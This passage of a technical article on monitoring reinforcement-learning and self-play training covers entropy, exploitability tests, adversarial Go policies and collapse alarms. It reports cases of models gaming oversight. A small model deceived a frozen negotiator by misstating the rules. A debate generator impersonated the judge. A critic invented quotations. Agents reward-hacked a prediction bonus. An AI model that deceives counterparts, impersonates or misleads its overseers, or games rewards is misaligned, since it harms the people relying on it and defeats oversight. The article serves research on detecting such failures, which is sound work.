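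A second experiment avoids that problem. Nicolicioiu and colleagues had models find routes through graphs and counted how many kinds of route each model used. The self-distilled model had both the lowest entropy and the least variety. But when they gave GRPO a bonus for using different routes, variety increased and the model did better on graphs that required variety, while entropy stayed about the same as under ordinary GRPO.

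They explain the loss of variety by how the teacher gets its solution, which is usually one of the student's own correct answers. A common method is more likely to supply this example, and the teacher then favours answers that resemble it. Suppose the student uses one correct method 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, a ratio of 3 to 1. An ideal reinforcement learner that rewards both equally, with a penalty for leaving the starting policy, keeps that ratio. In self-distillation, the ratio is multiplied by

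e^(d / (1 + β))

where β is the strength of the penalty and d is how much more the examples raise the log-probability of the common method than of the rare one. If d is 1 and β is 0, the ratio becomes about 8 to 1, and the rare method's share falls from 25% to 11%. The formula assumes a fixed teacher, whereas the teacher in their experiments followed the student, which could strengthen the effect.

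Token entropy can rise during this process because it measures variation in wording as well as in method. Suppose two models write 100-token answers. The first uses two methods with equal probability but always words each the same way, so its entropy is ln 2 / 100, or 0.007 nats per token. The second always uses one method but picks between two synonyms with equal probability at each of 20 positions, so its entropy is 0.139 nats per token, 20 times higher. Differences in wording may therefore explain the science results, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not identify the source of the extra entropy.

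### When entropy and gradients rise together

Entropy can also rise because a model is degrading. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation to the released Qwen3-4B model and to its base model, which they had already trained on worked solutions and then with GRPO.

| Measure on competition mathematics | Released model, before | Released model, after | Retrained base model, before | Retrained base model, after |
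|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 62.3% | 57.9% | 33.7% | 3.5% |
| pass@8 | 79.2% | 75.8% | 60.8% | 14.2% |
| Answers in the required format | 97.1% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 5.6% |
| Average length in tokens | 17,800 | 19,900 | 14,200 | 37,600 |

In the run that collapsed, the student's entropy rose together with the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the loss gradient. In the released model's run, both stayed bounded or fell. Li and colleagues consider a joint rise a useful warning of collapse, but say that no single curve reliably predicts final performance. The released model, for example, lost more than four points of accuracy without triggering the warning. Li and colleagues did not measure how many steps before collapse the joint rise appeared.

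The loss function suggests one way the two could rise together. It sums p_T × ln(p_T / p_S) over tokens, where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's, but caps each token's term at 0.05. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A student that matches them has a loss of zero. A student that gives each token 0.5 would have a loss of 0.37 without the cap, but with the cap its loss is −0.11. The second student therefore has a lower loss than the first, even though its entropy is about twice as high (0.69 compared with 0.33).

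At a perfect match, the pulls towards the two tokens cancel and the gradient is zero. Once the cap applies to the more likely token, the pull towards that token disappears and nothing opposes the pull towards the less likely one. The gradient and the entropy can then grow together. Negative losses appeared in these runs, which is consistent with this explanation. But the released model was trained with the same cap and did not collapse, so the cap cannot be the whole cause.

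*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) explains that entropy and gradient size are also connected in ordinary reinforcement learning. Making a token with probability p more likely changes its score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.03 when p is 0.97 and 0.75 when p is 0.25. A model with very low entropy therefore makes small updates, while one with higher entropy can make larger updates from the same advantages. This would make a joint rise in entropy and gradient size more dangerous, because a model that has become less certain can also change faster.

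### Raising entropy without restoring behaviour

A common response to falling entropy is to add an entropy bonus, a multiple of H, to the training objective. The bonus rewards uncertainty wherever it occurs, so a model can increase its bonus by varying its wording, as in the synonym example, without recovering any lost solutions.

A model can also increase its entropy bonus by making mistakes. Suppose a model is certain of every token and then moves 1% of its probability evenly across a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Its entropy rises from zero to about 0.17 nats, the same as for the sharp distribution above. But more than 99% of its 500-token answers would then contain at least one random token, so nearly every answer would have an error even though the logged entropy looked healthier.

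Cui and colleagues found simple entropy bonuses ineffective and instead restricted updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov ignores the updates for some of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to them. The researchers report average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one in the *Recipe* documentation for verl, a training library that includes both methods.

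Even targeted entropy control does not guarantee a stable run. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000, and it did not recover. Its answers ran to the maximum length, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the time of the collapse, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov had no tokens to act on. Clip-Cov could not restart learning because nearly every answer was failing.

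### What to check when entropy falls

A fall in entropy is a reason to check held-out accuracy, pass@k at a large k, and the solve-rate histogram for a fixed batch of tasks.

| Held-out accuracy | pass@k at large k | Solve rates on fixed tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady or rising | More all-pass groups, fewer all-fail groups | Normal learning |
| Rising or steady | Falling | More all-pass and all-fail groups | The solver is losing less common solutions |
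| Steady | Steady | Little change | A plateau, or less variety in wording |
| Falling | Falling | More all-fail groups, or more all-pass groups if the reward is agreement | Collapse |

The pattern in the second row warrants action before accuracy falls. In the theorem-proving loop of Bailey and colleagues, the solver's entropy fell quickly and solve rates bunched in this way. The pattern in the first row is the most common false alarm. Entropy can also dip temporarily in healthy runs of tool-using agents.

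When entropy rises, developers should check the gradient norm, response length, the share of responses cut off at the token limit and the share with a readable final answer. A rise is less worrying if these stay stable and pass@k improves. If length and the gradient norm rise while fewer answers are readable, the held-out test is worth running at once, even if the reward still looks normal.

Comparing entropy between runs also takes care, because a run that learns faster will usually lose entropy sooner. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) therefore compares runs at the same training score instead of the same step. The paper tests a version of GRPO that reuses selected answers from earlier steps. At similar scores, this version reached low entropy later than a run that generated more new answers, so slower learning alone did not explain its slower fall in entropy.

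## Testing against opponents trained to win

Policy entropy measures how varied a model's choices are, but it doesn't measure whether an opponent can beat the model. In competitive self-play, such as board games, negotiation and debate, developers can test for weaknesses by training a second agent to beat a frozen copy of the model.

### An even score against a copy

In a symmetric game, a model that plays an exact copy of itself scores 50%, counting draws as half a win. This is true of both a program that moves at random and a world champion, so a 50% self-play win rate doesn't show how strong a model is.

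Win rates against earlier versions are only slightly better. A rock-paper-scissors player that cycles through the three moves always beats its previous version but never improves.

The two players in debate have different roles, so the win rate can settle at any level. The generator and the critic can both improve, or both get worse, without changing the win rate. Kenton and colleagues point out that both players' strategies can keep changing while the win rate is stable.

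### Exploitability

The best response to a policy is the strategy that earns the most against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define two measures based on best responses for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For player i with policy πᵢ, the shortfall is

δᵢ = vᵢ* − vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ))

Here vᵢ* is the average payoff that optimal play guarantees player i, b(πᵢ) is the best response to πᵢ, and vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ)) is what player i earns against it. For two players,

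NashConv = δ₁ + δ₂

exploitability = NashConv / 2

Both measures are zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. The guaranteed payoffs v₁* and v₂* cancel in the sum, so NashConv is the two best responses' total payoff, and developers don't need to know either value.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20% of the time. Against a copy of itself it wins 31% of games, loses 31% and draws the rest, for an average payoff of zero. An opponent that always makes the same choice does as follows:

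| Opponent's choice | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

The best response is paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.3. A player that chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, and one that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. The cycling player's exploitability therefore stays at 1 throughout training.

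A strong opponent cannot replace a best response, because it may not exploit a player's weaknesses. The player that chooses each option equally often breaks even on average against every opponent, including the 50/30/20 player and one that always plays rock. Timbers and colleagues found the same problem in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, when they matched a near-optimal player against an agent they had trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The near-optimal player won, but it earned only about 30% of what a best response would have earned.

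### Training a best-response agent

Rock-paper-scissors has three options to check, but no-limit Texas hold'em for two players has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for an exact calculation. However, once one player's policy is frozen, the other player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed environment. Developers can therefore train a best-response agent to approximate the exact best response:

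1. Freeze a checkpoint, including its sampling temperature and any search it uses to choose moves.
2. Train a new agent to beat it, with a fixed budget of training steps. If the game has different roles, train one agent for each role.
3. Play new games with the agent's random exploration switched off, and record its average payoff.
4. Record how many training steps the agent needed to reach a chosen payoff, such as a 60% win rate.
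5. Repeat with later checkpoints, using the same budget and settings.

The sampling temperature in step 1 can greatly change the result. At a temperature of 0.5, the 50/30/20 player chooses rock 66% of the time and its exploitability rises from 0.3 to 0.55. If it always makes its most likely choice, its exploitability is 1.

Step 4 matters because the final payoff can hide large differences in strength. As Timbers and colleagues explain, a strong chess player that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a player that always resigns. The two players differ in how much training an opponent needs to find the winning strategy.

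The compute required limits how often developers can run the test. If each best-response agent takes 5% of the compute of the main run, testing ten checkpoints adds 50% to that total. Unless developers pause the main run while each agent trains, waiting for the result also shortens the lead time.

### How much a trained agent finds

Timbers and colleagues checked their method on games where they could calculate the exact answer. Their agents combined a neural network with a search that had access to the frozen player's policy. The hold'em figures are in big blinds (a standard betting unit) per game.

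| Game | Frozen player | Exact NashConv | NashConv found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained with A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained with A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Texas hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Texas hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |
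| Texas hold'em | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |

In both small games, the agent trained with A2C was slightly more exploitable than a player that moved at random.

A best-response agent can't earn more on average than the exact best response, so its payoff is a lower bound on the most an opponent could win on average. The bound was close to the exact value in most of these tests, but it was almost a third too low for the player that always calls. Such differences in accuracy could distort a trend. If two checkpoints both had a true NashConv of 1, and the agent found 97% of it in the first and 69% in the second, the measured value would fall by 0.28 even though the true value hadn't changed.

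Testing against several kinds of opponent helps. A search method designed for poker found 99% of the weakness of a player that always calls, but only 65% of a random player's. Each result is a lower bound on the tested player's weakness, so the highest is the most informative. Developers should then test the highest-scoring opponent again on new games, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

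A best-response agent can also fail completely. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained agents against checkpoints of their version of AlphaZero. The agents beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps but none from 100,000 steps or later. The later checkpoints were still far from perfect, since their policy network without search could not beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program. The researchers think the agents never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from, like a solver whose attempts all fail. On a graph, the agents' failure would look like a sudden gain in the checkpoints' robustness.

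One remedy is to train the best-response agent against easier opponents first, such as early checkpoints or the current checkpoint with less search, and move it to harder ones when its win rate passes a threshold. If it still wins no games, the result is better recorded as "no exploit found within this budget" than as an exploitability of zero.

### Falling payoffs in Liar's Poker

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) tracks the results of this kind of test over a self-play run. The agent, Solly, plays a small version of Liar's Poker, in which players hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid succeeds and pays each opponent one unit if it fails.

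For the three-player game, the researchers froze checkpoints of Solly and trained a small neural network against two copies of each checkpoint. Each network trained for one million steps in a fixed seat. The researchers evaluated it on 1,000 rounds every 5,000 steps and averaged the last ten evaluations.

The best-response agents earned about 1.0 unit per round, out of a maximum of 2, against an early checkpoint (10,000 training steps) but only about 0.25 against advanced ones. An average over 1,000 rounds has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so sampling error cannot explain the fall. Payoffs were similar in all three seats, which makes it less likely that Solly had a weakness in one position.

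The fall could still have happened because the network was too small to beat a better player. Dewey and colleagues therefore tried a network with hidden layers four times as large, and it did no better. This makes the result more convincing, but they still describe it as a lower bound. The measure's usual guarantee also no longer holds with three players, because a policy that is optimal against some opponents may lose to a different pair.

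In the two-player game, Solly won about 9 units per 100 hands against OpenAI's o3 model but lost 12 (standard error 3) to a best-response agent trained to beat Solly. A developer who had tested Solly only against o3 would have missed this weakness.

Solly's run did not collapse, so these results show what the curve looks like when self-play is working, but not how early it would rise before a collapse.

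### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained best-response agents, which they call adversaries, against KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Self-play had made KataGo far stronger than any human.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely.

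They then trained a second adversary against the protected program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo lost more than 97% of games even with enough search to be superhuman, and it often predicted a win with over 99% confidence until a move or so before the capture. This attack took more compute than the first, about 14% of what was used to train KataGo.

Both adversaries beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. Ratings could not have revealed KataGo's weakness, because they rank all players in a single order. Several years of public use did not reveal it either. Self-play could not reveal it because KataGo's copies did not play the strategy that exposed it.

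Saved adversaries are not enough for monitoring. An adversary trained against one KataGo checkpoint often did badly against checkpoints from a different stage of training, which suggests that the checkpoints had different weaknesses. A saved adversary can therefore stop winning even though the current checkpoint is just as easy to beat in another way.

KataGo's developers ran into this problem when they added positions from the ring attack to its training. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a new version that used modest search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version, even when KataGo searched much more deeply.

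*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. New adversaries beat all three. The amount of search is the number of positions the defended program examined per move, and 64 is about enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

| Defence | Search per move | New adversary's win rate |
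|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve several different adversaries, so they don't show how search affects any single one.

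The nine-round experiment is the closest to a monitored training run. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo, using a little search, usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions beat it 81% of the time, after using less than 5% as much compute.

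The final adversary beat three intermediate versions that had looked more robust because the adversaries trained against them won few games. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. A plot of win rates by round would have shown three improvements that were not real.

The defences had some effect. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Recording only whether an exploit exists would have hidden this progress, which is another reason to log how much training and search each result required.

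Training against an adversary also makes that adversary less useful as a test. Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack, so good results against an adversary from the training loop are weak evidence of general robustness. Developers who train on one set of adversaries need to test with others.

### Exploiting frozen language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied the test to language models in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide a set of coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players send one message each, then state how many coins they want.

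The frozen player was GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort. The best-response agent was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, about 17 times smaller. Training changed only a small set of weights added to the model. After about 50 steps, the smaller model began to earn more than the larger one, and the gap kept growing. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for most of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

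This happened on average over three runs. A single run against GPT-5 nano followed a similar pattern. Both frozen models used low reasoning effort, so they might resist better if they reasoned for longer.

Piche and colleagues also trained players with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how a player's choices affect its opponent's rewards. These players tended to cooperate but retaliated when an opponent became greedy. New agents trained against them learned to cooperate and did not earn more than those players did.

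In Trust-and-Split, both players can gain by giving the coins to whoever values them more, so the opponent with the highest reward doesn't necessarily do the most damage, as it would in a zero-sum game. A best-response agent's reward may rise because it exploits the frozen player or because the two have started to cooperate. Developers should therefore log both players' rewards. If the agent's reward rises while the frozen player's falls, as with GPT-OSS-120B, that suggests exploitation. An opponent trained only to harm the frozen player might still do more damage, so the result is not a worst case.

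### High exploitability without collapse

Exploitability and collapse can occur separately. KataGo was highly exploitable but still superhuman at ordinary Go. GPT-OSS-120B had not trained on Trust-and-Split, so its losses were not evidence that any training loop had failed.

In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents that improved steadily against a fixed group of strong opponents but remained highly exploitable. Diplomacy is a seven-player game of shifting alliances, and in this version players cannot talk. The strongest exploit the researchers found changed little during training and still won 48% of games against six copies of a final agent, when an equally strong player would win about 14%. An alarm that stopped training whenever an exploit won more than, say, 40% of games would have ended a successful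 run.

Anthony and colleagues also tested a weaker exploit, which used general-purpose estimates of which moves were promising and which positions were good, and only a few samples of the opponents' likely moves. This version became less successful as training went on. The agents were becoming harder to exploit quickly, even though a well-informed opponent could still beat them. Testing with both a small and a large budget would show both.

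Exploitability can also be low after a collapse. Piche and colleagues trained models with ordinary self-play on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The models began partly cooperative but drifted towards constant defection, which gives each player 1 point per round. Players trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96 points. The best response to a player that always defects is to defect too, so a best-response agent would gain no advantage over that player. The test result would look excellent even though both players had lost most of their potential reward.

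A change in exploitability is therefore more informative than its level. If newly trained agents earn a higher payoff at a fixed budget, or need fewer steps to win, the policy has probably become more brittle. Collapse is more likely if held-out performance also falls. If held-out performance is still rising, the policy may be improving overall but have a specific weakness, old or new, which should be repaired but doesn't necessarily require returning to an earlier checkpoint.

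### Matches between checkpoints

A cheaper test requires no extra training. Developers save checkpoints at regular intervals, play them against one another and arrange the results in a grid. Here is the grid for the cycling rock-paper-scissors player, with the payoff of the row's version against the column's:

| | Version 1 (rock) | Version 2 (paper) | Version 3 (scissors) | Version 4 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
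| Version 1 (rock) | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Version 2 (paper) | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Version 3 (scissors) | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Version 4 (rock) | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If training made steady progress, each version would beat all earlier ones, and every entry below the diagonal would be positive. Here, each version beats the one just before it, but version 3 loses to version 1 and version 4 loses to version 2. Comparing only neighbouring versions would not have revealed this cycle.

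Anthony and colleagues built such grids for Diplomacy, with one copy of the row's checkpoint playing six copies of the column's. Nearly every checkpoint beat all the earlier ones. In one run, the fourth checkpoint beat its predecessors but lost to later checkpoints by a wider margin than those predecessors did. It had probably found a strategy that worked well at the time but was easy to counter.

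They also treated the choice of checkpoint as a game itself and calculated how often a sensible player would choose each one. In their runs, the player would choose the most recent checkpoint most of the time. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the player would spread its choices across all three strategies. These frequencies summarize a large grid in a few numbers, which can be plotted as new checkpoints arrive.

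When the roles differ, the rows and columns stand for different players. Kenton and colleagues tested their debaters with critic checkpoints as rows and generator checkpoints as columns. Each row shows whether later generators do better against the same critic, and each column shows whether later critics do better against the same generator.

The generator's win rate against a fixed critic rose until about 40% of the way through training, while the critic improved visibly for only about the first 25%. After the 40% point, neither improved consistently, which fits the plateau in the generator's accuracy at around the same time. The self-play win rate could not have shown when each player stopped learning.

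Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling, but they compared each checkpoint only with opponents from the same point in training and from 5% of training earlier or later. In a slow cycle, each checkpoint could beat the one just before it and still lose to much older ones. The plateau makes a strong cycle less likely, because in a strong cycle each checkpoint would have kept beating the one before it. Adding a few matches between distant checkpoints would test for cycling better.

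A full grid of 20 checkpoints has 190 pairings in a symmetric game and 400 when the roles differ. With 200 games per pairing, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points near 50%. In a grid of 400, about 20 entries would differ from their true values by more than two standard errors by chance. Patterns along whole rows and columns are therefore more reliable than single entries.

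The grid contains only strategies the run has already produced. KataGo could have beaten every earlier version of itself and still lost to the ring attack. Matches between checkpoints can reveal cycling and forgotten counter-strategies, but finding new weaknesses requires an opponent trained to win. Some loops, including the one Piche and colleagues built, also train against past versions. Developers of such loops should keep a few checkpoints out of training so that matches against them remain a fair test.

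### Opponents for judges and task-writers

A generator trained to win an overseer's approval serves the same purpose as a best-response agent in self-play. Developers can freeze the overseer, train a new copy of the generator against it for a fixed number of steps, and measure how many of the generator's wrong answers the overseer accepts.

The debate study's runs without a critic were an experiment of this kind. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Reading the winning answers therefore revealed a specific weakness that developers could fix.

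The generator earns approval for right answers as well as for wrong ones that the overseer accepts, so its reward doesn't measure exploitation alone. With labelled answers, developers can reward the generator only when the overseer accepts a wrong answer. Its average reward is then the share of its answers that are wrong and accepted. This test is harsher than ordinary training because the generator has no reason to solve the problem. The result is therefore best compared with results from the same test on earlier versions of the overseer.

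An overseer can also reject correct answers. To find this weakness in a debate, developers can train a different opponent, a critic that tries to win against solutions they know to be correct. Kenton and colleagues saw what such attacks might look like when they weakened the judge. The critic easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the question.

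Task-writing needs more care. Rewarding a new proposer only for a frozen solver's failures would again favour impossible tasks, and every solver would look equally exploitable. One way round this is to keep an earlier solver for comparison. The new proposer's reward is then

reward = earlier solver's solve rate − current solver's solve rate

This applies only to tasks whose answers an independent source has checked. An impossible task gets a reward of 0 because both solvers fail. A task that the earlier solver gets right 80% of the time and the current one 30% of the time gets 0.5. A high reward suggests that the current solver has lost an ability. Developers should measure both solve rates again from new attempts, because a search for large differences also finds tasks on which the current solver was unlucky.

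This test adapts the best-response agent and is not an established measure of exploitability. It cannot find weaknesses that both solvers share, and a large general improvement may come with a few lost tasks. The test is most useful for finding tasks to add to the held-out reference.

To test the proposer instead, developers can freeze it and train a new solver on its tasks. If the solver soon earns nearly full reward but its held-out accuracy does not improve, the tasks may be trivial or repetitive, or their answers may be wrong. The test is most informative if the new solver starts from the original base model, which still has room to improve on the held-out tasks.

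## Turning the signals into an alarm

Developers who track a best-response agent's payoff, an entropy curve, or a solve-rate histogram still have to decide whether to stop the run. An alarm is a rule, set in advance, that specifies the signals, their thresholds, and what developers will do when the readings cross them. Developers can judge the rule by how many collapses it detected, how early it detected them, and how many healthy runs it interrupted.

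### The dark room

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested an alarm in this way. The agents act in fixed text environments, mainly ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and a program checks their rewards. The study involves no self-play or overseer training, but its agents trained with GRPO and collapsed while one part of their behaviour looked perfect.

An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These changes mostly cancel over an episode, so they add at most 0.1 to the total, which looks harmless next to the task reward of 10.

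GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which made the small prediction reward dangerous. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ only slightly, because of the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. Suppose four rewards are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their standard deviation is 0.022, so the highest gets an advantage of +1.34. It would still get +1.34 if all four were a tenth as large. In Wang's runs, which pooled every step of a group's attempts, these advantages reached 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Cutting the weight of the prediction reward tenfold made no difference.

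The agents responded by making their surroundings predictable. One collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It predicted perfectly and completed no tasks. It also made fewer invalid actions than the healthy agent, so a formatting check would have scored it higher. When Wang removed the division, the success rate ended at 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% reached without any prediction reward.

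### From falling entropy to a combined rule

Policy entropy fell before these collapses, but it also dipped in three kinds of run that didn't collapse:

- A run without the division dipped to 0.095 while it was succeeding.
- A run with a cap on the prediction reward's influence dipped to 0.094 while its prediction accuracy was falling.
- A run that learned the predictions through a separate loss, with no reward for them, reached 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

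*What Broke & Why* treats a steady decline from about 0.4 towards less than 0.05 as a sign that collapse is coming. Stopping at 0.05 would have ended the third run just before its success rate doubled.

Wang therefore required that entropy had declined, prediction accuracy had reached at least 0.95, and average episode length had reached at least 95% of the limit (47.5 of 50 steps in ALFWorld). The rule uses the run's history because the three changes occur one after another.

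Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, froze the rule, and applied it once to 14 other runs. It detected all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. Among the 11 healthy runs it raised one alarm, on an agent rewarded for stating its confidence. That agent had matched the baseline during training, but in a later test of 140 tasks it scored 38.6% to the baseline's 42.9%. The agent never collapsed, so the alarm was false, though it may have reflected a real weakness.

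Two of the 11 healthy runs had supplied the entropy dips that led Wang to combine signals, so they were not an independent test of the rule. Wang also left one finished run off the list and did not score the rule on five later collapses.

The rule cannot detect some collapses. When Wang trained 8-billion-parameter models with the separate prediction loss, two of three runs collapsed without their episodes running to the limit. In one of them, responses shrank from 179 tokens per step to 36. In a small version of WebShop, a shopping simulation, the prediction reward kept success near zero from the first step, so there was no healthy period in which to give a warning.

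### Too late to intervene

Wang measured lead time from the alarm to the start of a lasting period with success at or below 6.5%, but success starts to fall before that period. In the main run with a 4-billion-parameter model, success began to fall at about step 45 and reached zero at step 85. If the decline was similarly long in the run with the 13-step lead, the alarm came well after success began to fall.

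This matters because nothing that Wang tried after the turn worked:

- Training a collapsed model for 120 more steps brought no recovery.
- Gradually reducing the prediction reward to zero did not help, because the turn came while its weight was still at about two-thirds of the starting value. The last 30 or so steps had almost no prediction reward and showed no recovery.
- Removing the division 70 steps after success first hit zero left all 11 later evaluations at 0%.

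Intervening before performance began to decline did help. When Wang withdrew the prediction reward during the early period of improvement, the run finished at 40.1%. A run that excluded groups with only failed attempts from the start of training finished at 39.6%.

Entropy rose again after collapse, to between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on model size, while success stayed at zero. A rise in entropy is therefore not evidence that the model has recovered.

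But low success isn't always permanent. The third 8-billion-parameter run scored zero on three evaluations between steps 20 and 30, then climbed to 85.0% in the final test. A rule that stopped training after three zeros would have ended the best run of that method.

### How much three of three proves

Three detections out of three is a perfect score on a very small test. A rule that catches only 29% of collapses would still catch three in a row about 2.5% of the time, since 0.29³ ≈ 0.025. The exact 95% interval for the detection rate therefore runs from 29% to 100%. For n detections out of n, the lower limit is

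lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

It takes about 35 detections without a miss to raise this limit to 90%.

The rule raised one false alarm in 11 healthy runs, a rate of 9% with an interval from 0.2% to 41%. Without the two healthy runs that influenced the rule, the rate is one in nine, and the interval's upper limit rises to 48%. These intervals assume that future runs resemble the ones tested, which all used Qwen3 models and similar settings.

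A larger test was less encouraging. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested whether monitors could distinguish 100 failed training runs from 200 matched healthy ones before the failures happened. The best language models had an AUC of 0.73 when the failure was 2% of the training budget away, and between 0.61 and 0.67 when it was 10% away. In a second test, the monitors checked each run repeatedly and were allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best monitor, a set of decision trees using training-curve statistics, caught 41% of the failures.

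One simple threshold on the KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its reference model, did better. But Zhao and colleagues had used the same criterion to label 38 of the 100 failures, so the result partly reflects how they defined failure. The same problem could arise in self-play if developers defined collapse as low entropy and then tested an entropy alarm.

### How often an alarm is right

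The detection rate is the share of collapsing runs that set off the alarm. Someone responding to an alarm needs to know the share of alarms that come from collapsing runs, which also depends on how common collapse is. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of collapses, has a false-alarm rate of 9%, and monitors 1,000 runs, of which 100 will collapse. It goes off in 90 of the collapsing runs and 81 of the 900 healthy ones, so only 53% of alarms come from collapsing runs.

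| Share of runs that collapse | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |

The best monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested had a detection rate of 41% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If one run in ten collapsed, only about 19% of its alarms would be correct.

A second test can greatly improve these odds. Suppose developers follow each alarm with a held-out test that confirms 90% of real collapses and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. Of the 171 alarms above, the test would confirm 81 real ones and about four false ones, so 95% of confirmed alarms would be right. This assumes the two tests don't make the same mistakes, which is a reason to confirm a log-based alarm with labelled answers rather than another curve from the log.

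How sure developers need to be depends on what they will do next. If acting saves L steps of training when the alarm is right and wastes c steps when it is wrong, acting pays when the probability of collapse is above

c / (c + L)

Suppose a missed collapse wastes 300 training steps. A held-out test that takes as much compute as two steps is worth running if the probability of collapse is above 0.7%. A rollback that discards 100 good steps is worth doing only if that probability is above 25%. The threshold for running a test should therefore be much lower than for a rollback.

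### Checking again and again

Repeated checks multiply false alarms. If each check has a probability q of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, a healthy run has a 39% chance of a false alarm over 50 checks and a 78% chance over 150. Tracking more signals has the same effect, since eight signals at 20 checkpoints make 160 checks. Neighbouring readings usually move together, so the real chances are lower, but they still rise with the number of checks.

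Developers can avoid it by calibrating on whole runs instead of single readings:

1. Collect finished healthy runs with the same setup as the run to be monitored.
2. Find the most extreme value that the signal reached in each of them.
3. Set the threshold at the most extreme of these values.

If the new run is also healthy and comes from the same setup, the chance that it will go past all n earlier runs is at most 1/(n + 1), so 19 healthy runs are enough to keep the false-alarm rate for an entire run at or below 5%. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors language models used for machine maintenance, gives the same minimum of 19 runs. With only five healthy runs, the guaranteed limit rises to 17%, which is why *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) could not set a 10% threshold from five runs of a real robot.

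Few developers have 19 finished runs of the same self-play setup. Smaller pilot runs can help, but a threshold on entropy or response length may not carry over to a larger model. If there are only a few comparable runs, it is safer to let log-based alarms trigger a test and never a rollback.

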